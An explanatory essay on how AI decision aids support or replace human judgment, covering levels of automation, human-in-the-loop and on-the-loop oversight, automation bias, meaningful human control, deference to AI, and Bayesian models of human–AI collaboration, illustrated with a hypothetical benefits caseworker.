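# AI decision aids that replace human judgment and those that support it

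## Decision aids and the people around them

An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a score, ranking, option or recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Judges read risk scores before they set bail, radiologists read scans on which software has marked suspicious areas, and welfare officials read estimates of how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. The usual argument for these aids is that software can find patterns across more records than anyone could read, while the person contributes information missing from the records and an understanding of what the decision is for. The person's contribution varies widely. Some people use an aid to reach their own judgment, while others sign off on its output, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which has happened.

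A hypothetical caseworker in a city benefits office handles the claim of a man who works shifts in a warehouse and receives a monthly housing payment. A program compares his bank deposits with his declared income and gives his claim a fraud score of 87 out of 100, because his March deposits were nearly double what he had declared. The caseworker has dealt with his employer before and knows that the firm pays late, so two months' wages sometimes arrive together.

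Suppose the score only informs her. She sees it at the top of the file and decides to check the March deposits. She then calls the employer and lets the payment continue. The program changed what she examined, but she reached the conclusion herself.

Suppose the program turns the score into a proposal to suspend the payment, and her screen offers two buttons, accept and reject. Nothing happens until she clicks one of them. Clicking "reject" is an override, which means that a person rejects or changes what the system proposed. She has forty proposals to clear by the end of the day, and she has to fill in a form giving her reasons when she rejects one, but not when she accepts one. If she tends to accept such proposals even when the file contains a letter from the employer, she shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite other available evidence against it.

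Finally, suppose the program suspends the payment at midnight on Thursday unless she intervenes. She can still read the file, telephone the employer and stop the suspension. But if she is ill on Thursday, the payment stops without anyone having formed a view of the claimant. The program is barely an aid any more, because it makes the decision and leaves her to object.

A person is usually said to be "in the loop" if no decision can be issued without their contribution, and "on the loop" if the system decides by default and they can stop or change what it does. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The midnight deadline puts the caseworker on the loop. But she is in the loop both when she makes her own assessment and when she clears forty proposals with two buttons, so the label does not distinguish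 the two cases that matter most to the claimant.

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's recommendation, is the easiest figure for an office to collect, but it doesn't show whether the system supports human judgment or replaces it. A suspension that a caseworker investigated and endorsed raises the rate as much as one that took effect without her review.

### Stages and levels of automation

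Engineers have a finer vocabulary for these differences. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ladder of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, applied a version of the ladder to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The full ladder, which best describes the selection of decisions, also appears in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). Applied to the benefits office, the ladder runs as follows.

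| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | The caseworker works from the file |
| 2 | Sets out every available action | The screen lists all the steps that the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the actions to a few | The screen shows "request documents" and "suspend" |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The screen shows "suspend" |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The program suspends the payment once she clicks "accept" |
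| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The program suspends the payment on Thursday unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | She receives a notice of the suspension |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | She learns of the suspension if she looks it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | She may never learn of the suspension |
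| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | She has no part in the matter |

A person can keep the whole decision and still lose much of the control when an earlier stage is automated. A fraud score automates the analysis of information. If the score only informs the caseworker, analysis is highly automated while decision selection stays at level 1. But the National Research Council also listed filtering as a way to automate information, and extreme filtering removes items from the display altogether. If the office sends the caseworker only files that score above 70, she decides every case she sees, but the score determines which cases reach her. A fraudulent claim that scores 40 keeps drawing money without any human decision.

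The Council advised basing the level of automation on uncertainty and risk. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable consequences, so a computer may safely do more of that task. The consequences of an instruction to a pilot are less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may carry it out wrongly, so the Council wanted such decisions kept at the lower levels of automation. By the same reasoning, a benefits office could let a program send reminder letters long before it let one stop anyone's rent money.

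The ladder is a limited guide to behaviour. The Council described the levels as qualitative and relative, so a move from 4 to 5 need not equal a move from 8 to 9. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed with him that predictions from models of this type often fail to match what people do in complex working systems, and that factors beyond human information processing probably shape the result. A level describes what a system permits, but not the caseworker's forty proposals or her extra form, which may explain most of her clicks.

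### From approval to veto

At levels 5 and 6, the caseworker sees the same file and the same proposal, and she has the same power to refuse. But if she does nothing, the payment continues at level 5 and stops at level 6. Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

Suppose the program proposes 200 suspensions a week, one in ten of them mistaken, and the caseworker has time to examine 50 properly. Of the 150 she does not reach, about 15 concern honest claimants. If each suspension needs her approval, all 150 payments continue, including about 135 that should have stopped. If suspensions take effect unless she objects, all 150 payments stop, and about 15 people lose money to which they are entitled. In choosing a default, the office is therefore choosing which error it would rather make in the cases nobody examines.

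But offices rarely let 150 proposals pile up each week. A manager sets a target, and the caseworker accepts the remaining 150 in half an hour. The approval system then produces the same suspensions as the veto system would have, and each one has her name on it.

In air defence, speed can shrink the step between approval and veto almost to nothing. According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), Israel's Iron Dome system detects an incoming rocket and recommends a response to an operator, who must decide at once whether to give the command to fire. Formally, that is level 5. The American C-RAM, a rapid-firing gun that destroys rockets and mortar shells in flight, is harder to place. A US Army publication said that an operator certifies the target, which sounds like approval. Peter Singer, an expert on robotic warfare, said that the operator really has only a veto, with half a second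 to use it, and will seldom challenge what looks like the machine's better judgment. The two descriptions fall on opposite sides of the step, but the operator probably could not feel the difference.

Human Rights Watch sensibly concluded from such cases that a weapon should count as fully autonomous if a human was on the loop but supervised it so little that they were in effect out of the loop. It also described a South Korean sentry robot, the SGR-1, that could not fire without a human command but reportedly had an automatic mode as well. On such equipment, changing a single setting can replace the operator's judgment instead of supporting it, and a description of the hardware will not show which setting is in use.

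More time would help only a person who can judge the proposal, and automation tends to erode that ability. The classic statement of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over in an emergency requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge called watching the system "an impossible task", because a firm installs the system to do the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well.

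The benefits office is in the same position if it bought the program because its caseworkers missed too much fraud and now relies on those caseworkers to notice the program's mistakes. But the argument is weaker when the person has information the system lacks. Bainbridge had in mind decisions that designers can specify completely, which a computer then makes faster and on more data than any person could check in the moment. The caseworker who knows about the late wages can question the program's decision without matching its calculations, as long as she has time to make a telephone call and a reason to think it worth making.

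### Where "in the loop" came from

These arrangements are hard to describe partly because the word "loop" has meant at least three things. In control engineering it was nearly literal. Sensors measure what a vehicle is doing, a controller works out a correction, the vehicle responds, and the sensors measure again. A pilot in this kind of loop steers the vehicle. NASA sponsored a series of volumes on the flight control of space vehicles that included "Man in the Loop" alongside titles such as "Rendezvous and Docking". Earl Wiener, writing on cockpit automation, argued against the long-standing advice that people should serve as monitors of automatic devices. He proposed decision support systems as a way to return pilots to a more active role in the control loop.

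Military planners applied the phrase "in the loop" to the sequence of steps that ends in the use of force. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a May 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, described the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) and predicted that people would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would watch how the system carried out some of its decisions. The same page promised that by 2047 technology would cut the time needed to complete the loop to microseconds or nanoseconds, and that people would keep the ability to override the system instantaneously. But no one can react within a microsecond, so people could override the fastest decisions only before or after the system acted.

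In the weapons debate, then, being in the loop means authorising the action, though terms still vary. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of a US Defense Department directive and found that the Department called a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons. The Department therefore classed a weapon with an attentive supervisor as autonomous, while its critics did not class it as fully autonomous.

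Machine learning researchers also use "human in the loop" to describe how a model is improved. A person labels examples or corrects outputs, and the model learns from the result. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, point out that in such systems the AI usually makes the decision and the person merely guides it, as when viewers' corrections tune a program that recommends videos. They contrast this with a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury and is warned by an AI system that the patient has diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or explain that the pain is acute, and the treatment would go ahead without the software. The researchers propose calling this second arrangement "AI-in-the-loop". Their examples of human-in-the-loop work include fraud detection, in which the AI flags suspicious transactions and humans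 confirm them. The caseworker with her two buttons is a human in the loop in their sense because the program is in charge, whereas a weapons lawyer would call her one because nothing happens without her consent.

An official who assures the public that there is a human in the loop may mean a person who steers the system, a person who signs off on its decisions, or a person whose clicks become training data. The public is likely to picture the first, while the contract may describe the second. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that all three roles now fall to one person, the user of an AI agent, which is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. That user must prevent unintended harm, authorise consequential actions and, often without intending to, supply material for further training. Repeated requests for permission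 produce what Mitchell and her colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Clearer terms would remove some of the confusion, but the caseworker's office still wouldn't know how much the program influences her decisions. Suppose she accepted 95 of last month's 100 proposals. Without the program, she might have suspended 90 of those 95 payments, or only 30. The agreement rate is 95 per cent either way. An aid's influence is how far decisions differ from those the same people would have made without it. The office cannot measure this from its log, which has no record of what she would have decided without the program. Strong influence is not a fault in itself, since a score may direct her to a page of bank deposits that she then interprets well. A person who insists on deciding alone may also do worse. Bainbridge mentions an experiment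 in which computer assistance lowered performance because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. It therefore remains unclear whose judgment determines whether the warehouse worker receives his rent money, and how anyone would find out.

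## What makes a decision a person's own

A simple way to judge whose decision it was to stop the warehouse worker's rent money is to ask what would have happened without the caseworker. Baum and Laux base their account of human involvement on this question. They call a person in the loop a gate, whose role is constitutive because the person's act is part of what makes the decision. They call a person on the loop a switch, whose role is corrective because a decision would be made even without that person.

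These terms describe a whole process, but a person's role in a single case can differ. Suppose the program will suspend a payment on Thursday unless the caseworker objects, and she objects on Wednesday. She is on the loop of the process, because it would have run without her. But she is in the loop for this outcome, because the payment continues only because she objected. If she leaves the next claim alone, the program decides the outcome without her. Someone who is in the loop of the whole process is in the loop for every outcome it produces. An auditor therefore cannot tell from one stopped suspension which arrangement the office uses, and has to find out what happens to claims that nobody touches.

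Whether a decision is a person's own also depends on where the process begins and ends. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routes, and able to influence the emergency braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand. Similarly, a caseworker may have to approve every suspension while the program alone decides which claims to flag.

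People on the loop can act at different times. Supervision is synchronous if the caseworker can stop a suspension before it takes effect. It is asynchronous if she reviews last month's suspensions and has the threshold changed, which may spare claimants in April but comes too late to help those suspended in March pay their rent. It is anticipatory if the office sets limits in advance, such as barring the program from suspending payments to households with children. Baum and Laux distinguish such limits from ordinary design because people set them for a particular system in use and revise them as they see how it behaves. Only synchronous supervision can make a person necessary to a particular outcome, but Baum and Laux think anticipatory limits may work for AI agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to review each action.

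A person's causal position does not determine how far their thinking depends on the system. Baum and Laux use the term complementary intelligence for cases where the person and the system each form a view and the person then combines them, as when a radiologist reads a mammogram that software has marked and also considers the patient's history. They use hybrid intelligence for cases where the person could not have formed the same judgment without the system, as when a surgeon operates through a headset that draws hidden tissue boundaries over the patient's body. A person on the loop can also be in a hybrid relationship. After long use of an early-warning system in intensive care, a clinician may see danger in the patterns that the system picks out, and may continue to do so even when overriding an alert.

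### Approval without judgment

A caseworker who clicks "accept" without opening the file fits the definition of a gate, because none of the forty suspensions awaiting her approval would take effect without her click. But a machine that clicked "accept" once a minute would produce the same result.

Baum and Laux accept this consequence. Their categories describe causal positions, and they say that someone who approves everything without judgment does not oversee the system. An attentive person who can intervene may protect claimants better than a bored person who must approve each decision. This counts against a common way of matching supervision to risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), for example, assigns a person in the loop to high-risk and medium-risk uses and a person on the loop to low-risk ones. That scheme gives the most protection where the risk is highest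 only if the people approving decisions actually judge them.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except that people rubber-stamp its decisions. In one of Wagner's cases, police search air travellers using an algorithm that combines passenger records with social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to a criminal group. Officers are allowed to ignore the algorithm's tips, but Wagner argues that in practice they follow them, partly for lack of time. The EU border agency Frontex reported that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. The police also use the searches to check the algorithm, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them. The officer remains personally liable for the search, even though the algorithm in effect chose it.

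Wagner's evidence that officers hardly ever skip a tip is weak, since it comes largely from conversations with people who know the field. Some officers can also adjust the algorithm after seeing the results. In Baum and Laux's terms, those officers have asynchronous control over future searches, even if they have little control over current ones.

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The operator has little time, lacks the right qualifications, gets little support in a demanding job, cannot see all the relevant information and has to adapt to the system. The operator also seldom disagrees with the machine and carries heavy legal liability, which suggests that the organisation wants someone to blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for a related wrong, in which people hand an action to a technology and so keep others from holding them to account for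 it.

The benefits office shows several of Wagner's signs, though rare disagreement, like a high agreement rate, proves little by itself.

### Tracking and tracing

An attentive caseworker and an idle one may make the same forty clicks, but they differ in what they would have done with different files. The tracking condition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) captures this difference. An arrangement satisfies the condition if the decision would change when the responsible people's relevant reasons changed.

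The idea comes from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reasons to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to leave the house. The behaviour comes from that person's own mind but doesn't respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same standard to people and machines acting together. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that the "system" in this theory includes the software and the surrounding people and institutions. Classic control engineering, according to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, concentrates instead on the causal link between a controller and a machine.

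Tracking also requires the system to respond to the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this requirement from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They illustrate it with an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and labeled its test pictures correctly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

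Their other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. An organisation can fail this condition even if it has both kinds of understanding, because different people may hold them. Suppose the program's engineers know that it wrongly counts late wages as hidden income, but assume that caseworkers will catch the errors and don't expect to answer for them. The manager accepts responsibility for the suspensions, but believes the program handles late wages correctly. No one involved both knows about the mistake and expects to answer for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

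### The caseworker's three jobs

When the score only informs her, the caseworker calls the employer and learns that the wages came late. If the employer had said they came on time, she would have asked the man about the extra money and perhaps suspended the payment. Her decision depends on whether he earned more than he declared, which is what she and the office care about. The arrangement tracks her reasons, at least in the files she opens and on the points she thinks to check.

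The outcome may be different when the caseworker has two buttons and forty proposals. Suppose the file contains a letter from the employer. If she clicks "accept" without reading it, the payment stops just as it would have without the letter, so tracking fails. The result does depend on the March deposits, since the program would have proposed nothing if they had been normal. But the program treats doubled deposits as a sign of hidden income, much as the wolf classifier treated snow as a sign of wolves. The two often occur together, but not in this case. A caseworker with the same screen, ten proposals and no extra form to fill in might have read the letter and clicked "reject".

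Under the midnight deadline, the letter can prevent the suspension if she has time to read it that week, but not if she is ill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for sufficient, not perfect, responsiveness, so someone has to decide how many unread suspensions are too many. A well-staffed office that lets its program suspend payments by default could easily be more responsive than an overworked office that requires staff to approve each suspension with a click.

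The midnight suspension might pass the test with no caseworker present, if the reasons that matter are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, whatever its driver thinks of them. Suppose lawmakers had decided that any unexplained rise in deposits must stop a payment until the claimant explains it. The program would then be carrying out their decision, and the caseworker's name on the file would be a formality. If the lawmakers instead meant to support everyone whose earnings were low enough, the program would track neither their reasons nor the caseworker's. People can therefore agree on what tracking is and still disagree about whose reasons count. Tracking someone's reasons can also serve bad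 ends, since the reasons themselves may be bad.

Kozlovski points out that even after someone has weighed all their reasons, no single option may come out best. If the caseworker cannot reach the employer, she may have equally good grounds to suspend the payment and to ask for documents. When the program proposes suspension and she accepts, the choice is consistent with her reasons, but they didn't determine it. A program that always broke such ties in favour of suspension could influence hundreds of cases without contradicting her.

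The tracking test may also be too easy to pass. After two years of working with fraud scores, a caseworker may find doubled deposits suspicious in themselves. Her decisions would then follow her reasons, but she would have learned those reasons from the program. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats autonomy as requiring both the competence to judge and values that are genuinely one's own, and warns that working with a decision aid can shift people's values without their noticing. The tracking test would not reveal such a shift, because it compares her decisions with the reasons she has now.

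### Choosing to defer

There is a serious case against the assumption made so far, that the caseworker's decisions are more her own the more she judges for herself. People rely on doctors and auditors without giving up control of their lives, and someone who knows the limits of her own judgment may use it best by trusting a better source. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) observes that many people would rather let an institution they trust make choices about their health or retirement plans, because they have limited attention or doubt their own knowledge. Insisting that they choose anyway can be paternalistic.

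Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the most demanding version of this argument "AI preemptionism". On this view, if a system is reliably more accurate than its user, the user should replace their own reasons with its verdict instead of weighing the two together, since adding the less reliable view risks lowering accuracy. Suppose the program judges 90 of 100 claims correctly, the caseworker alone judges 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 claims, and the program will be right on 27 of those, so she will probably be wrong each time she backs her own view against the program's. She could say that she decided once, on good evidence, to trust the program, and that her forty clicks merely carry out that decision.

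That would be a good defence if she had made the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has to answer for the result and cannot blame the coin. Deference can be a person's own act in the same way, but it brings duties. Pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they are supposed to check beforehand, or rely on others to check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. A caseworker who accepts proposals because rejecting them means filling in a form has not checked this. Her manager probably chose the program, in which case the decision to defer was the manager's.

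Sunstein's argument also fits the caseworker's job poorly. In his examples, people delegate choices about their own lives, and whether they should do so depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm errors would do. When the caseworker defers, she saves time, but the claimant bears the consequences of any mistake.

Lange's own answer to preemptionism is that deference must remain open to revision. A person should normally follow a system with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

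- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The caseworker's knowledge of late wages falls under the last of these. She can improve on the program without being more accurate overall, by recognising some of the seven claims on which she is right and it is wrong. Lange adds that users of AI are especially likely to miss such chances, because a system with an impressive record can seem to have taken everything into account already.

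In the remaining cases, the caseworker clicks the same thing whether she follows Lange's rule or preemptionism. The difference is in what she is ready to notice, and noticing takes time. She has to open a file to know that it contains a letter, so a rule that permits her to reconsider helps little if her workload prevents it.

She also needs some sign that the system may be failing. Radiologists can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and they pause the scan because the image will be inaccurate. Buijsman and colleagues argue that most AI systems give their users no comparable signal. Even a confidence rating can mislead, since small changes to an input can produce wildly wrong outputs with high confidence. A fraud score of 87 looks the same whether it comes from a second job or a slow payroll department. Without warning signs, people have to rely on the system's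 general record, which does little to help them decide which of the forty files to open.

Recognising a failure also takes skill. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends that organisations schedule practice without the aid and treat unaided performance as a measure of readiness. The caseworker's office could give her a few files each week without scores. She wouldn't have to do everything unaided. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who produces better code with an assistant may lose some ability to write code alone without any real loss of autonomy. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and to control their own values.

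A caseworker who defers to a program can still be exercising her own judgment, if she has good grounds for trusting it and would notice reasons to stop relying on it. If she approves a recommendation without reading it, the program's accuracy alone does not make the decision her own.

### The agency of the claimant

The warehouse worker has his own aims, but an office could pass every test above while telling him only that his rent money has stopped. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person the decision affects. Ji thinks it matters whether that person keeps enough room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

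Buijsman and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that studies of AI and autonomy have concentrated on people such as job candidates and prisoners seeking parole, and have paid less attention to the people who make decisions with AI support. Both complaints can be fair, because Ji is describing research on oversight, not autonomy.

Researchers on "recourse" study what an affected person could do to get a different result. A simple explanation for the warehouse worker might be that his payment would have continued if his March deposits had been lower, but he can't control when his employer pays him. Later researchers therefore look for changes within a person's control. Ji objects that even these proposals usually take the system's goal as given. The worker may want to argue that late wages are not extra income, and a list of ways to lower his score would not let him do so.

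Ji mainly discusses larger choices, such as a career or a course of study, whose value people cannot fully know in advance. A dispute over a housing payment is more ordinary, but Ji's point that mistakes do the most harm to people with few reserves applies to it directly. Restoring the payment in May will not give the man back a flat he lost in April. Ji calls for two measures when AI guidance has closed off a path: lasting records of the assumptions behind the recommendation, and help in returning to that path. A benefits office could adopt both.

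Giving the claimant a say can also improve the caseworker's judgment. The claimant knows why two months' wages arrived together, which is information the program lacks. If the office warns him before Thursday and lets him reply, he can supply the kind of information that Lange considers a reason to stop deferring. But if the caseworker accepts the file without reading the reply, the claimant will still lose the payment.

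## Mathematical models of when a person adds anything

Decision theory provides a way to measure the value of information such as the warehouse worker's reply. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it would reduce the expected loss from mistakes if someone used it perfectly. A signal can be anything that bears on the decision, such as a fraud score or a caseworker's knowledge of local employers.

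Suppose 60 of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent and all mistakes are equally bad. An office that knew nothing else would do best to suspend all 100 payments, and would be wrong 40 times. If the caseworker makes the best use of what she knows and is wrong 25 times, her information is worth 15 avoided mistakes. If the program alone is wrong 20 times, its score is worth 20. Someone who combined her information and the score perfectly might be wrong only 12 times, so the two together are worth 28.

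The marginal value of the AI's signal is what it adds to what the person already knows:

v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Here A is the AI's signal and H is the human's, so the program's marginal value is 28 − 15, or 13 avoided mistakes. The caseworker's marginal value is 28 − 20, or 8 avoided mistakes, even though she is less accurate than the program.

But nobody combines information perfectly. If she is wrong 22 times with the program's help, she has gained 3 of the possible 13. Amin and colleagues call the missing 10 a behavioural penalty. If she is wrong 30 times, the penalty is 18 and she would have done better without the program. Assistance does harm whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value. Their theorem shows that when mistakes are measured by squared error, the penalty is the average squared gap between the person's estimates and the ideal ones.

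An AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to what a person already knows. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent, which might justify a treatment that neither flag could alone. But an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing to the expert's knowledge, even if it would help a novice.

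### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease. A test comes back positive, and positive results are four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. The odds of disease are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. An AI then reads the same test result and also reports 80 per cent. If the doctor counts the AI's report as a second test, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If she treats patients only when the probability is above 90 per cent, she will now treat this one, although the AI's report gave her no new evidence.

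The AI's marginal value here is zero, but it has a strong influence because it changed the decision. If the AI had used a different and equally good test, a probability of 94 per cent would have been correct. The doctor needs to know what the AI's estimate is based on, and the AI's accuracy record does not show this.

It is less clear how often people make this mistake. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. Participants were then given an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. When the AI predicted "over", participants who had put the chance above about 62 per cent hardly moved on average. Participants moved most when the prediction contradicted a firm belief.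 So someone at 80 per cent who was told "over" would usually have stayed there, unlike the doctor.

The experiment doesn't rule out double counting in medicine. The AI gave no probability, so someone who was already 80 per cent sure could reasonably think that "more likely over 21" added no new information. Fewer than half the participants individually met the test for ignoring agreement above some threshold. In an earlier study of radiologists, a model that included double counting fitted well, although the radiologists also gave the AI too little weight overall.

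### From assistance to automation

The person's evidence and the AI's usually overlap only in part. Amin and colleagues suppose that the truth is a number, such as the severity of an illness, and that there are many small, imperfect clues to it. The person and the AI each have some of these clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each source also has a precision, which rises with the number of clues behind it.

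Let p be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h the person's precision and a the AI's. The expected squared error is 1/(p + h) for the person alone and 1/(p + a) for the AI alone. For a person who treats all the AI's clues as new, it is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a.

The first term is the error that would remain if nothing overlapped, and the second is the error the overlap adds. Setting both p and h to 1 gives the following results.

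| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | AI precision up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | AI precision up to 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | AI precision up to 1.00 | Never | Above 1.00 |

If the overlap between the person's information and the AI's is below half, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and the office should withhold it until it improves. At high overlap, double counting the shared information does so much harm that the office should use only the person or only the AI, whichever is better alone.

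Researchers call it augmentation when the assisted person does better than the person alone, and complementarity when the assisted person also does better than the AI alone. The middle column shows complementarity, where the gains can be small. At 67 per cent overlap, with a person and an AI of equal precision, assistance reduces the expected error by less than 4 per cent, while perfect use of the same AI would reduce it by 9 per cent.

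In every row, a good enough AI does best alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep using it the same way. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never make the result worse, so in this model automation does better only because people misuse the AI.

Even within the model, it is not "inevitable" that the AI will come to do best alone. Amin and colleagues allow for clues that the AI cannot reach, and its precision stops rising once it has used all the clues it can. It can do best alone only if it becomes more precise than the person, which never happens if the records available to it contain less evidence than the person has. A program that reads only bank deposits may never overtake a caseworker who knows the local employers, but an AI agent that could telephone those employers might.

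The same team later added distrust to the model. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that giving an AI too little weight can protect a person who double-counts. A weak AI starts to do harm once the overlap passes one half for someone who trusts it fully, and three quarters for someone who gives it half the proper weight. Training people to trust an accurate AI more could therefore make their decisions worse.

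Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, both now old. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. But the stronger model, GPT-4o, was more accurate alone than with a person, so this was augmentation without complementarity. The right amount of trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Because the overlap was fairly small, the data gave only weak evidence about whether people noticed it. Correlation neglect, the central assumption of the first model, has therefore had little testing.

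### Whose mistakes count

All these calculations need a loss function, a rule for how bad each mistake is, and the models assume that everyone shares the same one. People in the benefits office would disagree about it. If wrongly stopping a payment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing one, the office should suspend only when fraud is more than 90 per cent likely. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. When fraud is 80 per cent likely, the office would suspend the payment under the second threshold but not the first, even if everyone agreed about the evidence.

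The caseworker also has her own reasons to accept, such as avoiding the form for rejections. Removing the form would probably help more than training her in probability, which an analyst might recommend after classifying her extra acceptances as a behavioural penalty.

The assumption that human behaviour is fixed is just as doubtful. Amin and colleagues suggest studying how people learn about overlap through repeated use. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) models people's answers as depending on how the system presents its advice. A designer can then choose the presentation that leads to the best final decisions, even if that means showing a confidence figure that differs from the AI's own. Gao and colleagues warn that this risks manipulating people. If the caseworker tends to underweight the program, an office might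 reduce her mistakes by showing her 95 when the score is 87, but this would deprive her of the information she needs to judge for herself.

A loss function can include a penalty for making more mistakes about one group than another, as well as a measure of accuracy. A claimant's chance to reply is harder to include, because two procedures can produce the same decisions while only one gives the claimant a hearing. In these models, a caseworker would have zero marginal value if a program had all her information, but the claimant might still want someone who could explain the decision and answer for it.

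### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a program decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* as an improvement on rejection learning, in which a program hands the cases it is unsure about to a person. They pointed out that the person may be even worse at those cases. For example, if a program often misses melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor misses them even more often, the program should keep those cases despite its uncertainty.

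Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a standard mathematical form. One part of the system predicts the answer, another determines whether to defer, and both are trained on examples of the expert's past decisions. Under the ideal rule set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system defers when the person is at least as likely as the program to be right. If the program has a 90 per cent chance of being right about a claim, it should still pass the claim to a caseworker who gets 95 per cent of such claims right. The program then determines which claims she decides, as a filter would, but she judges them without a score to sway her.

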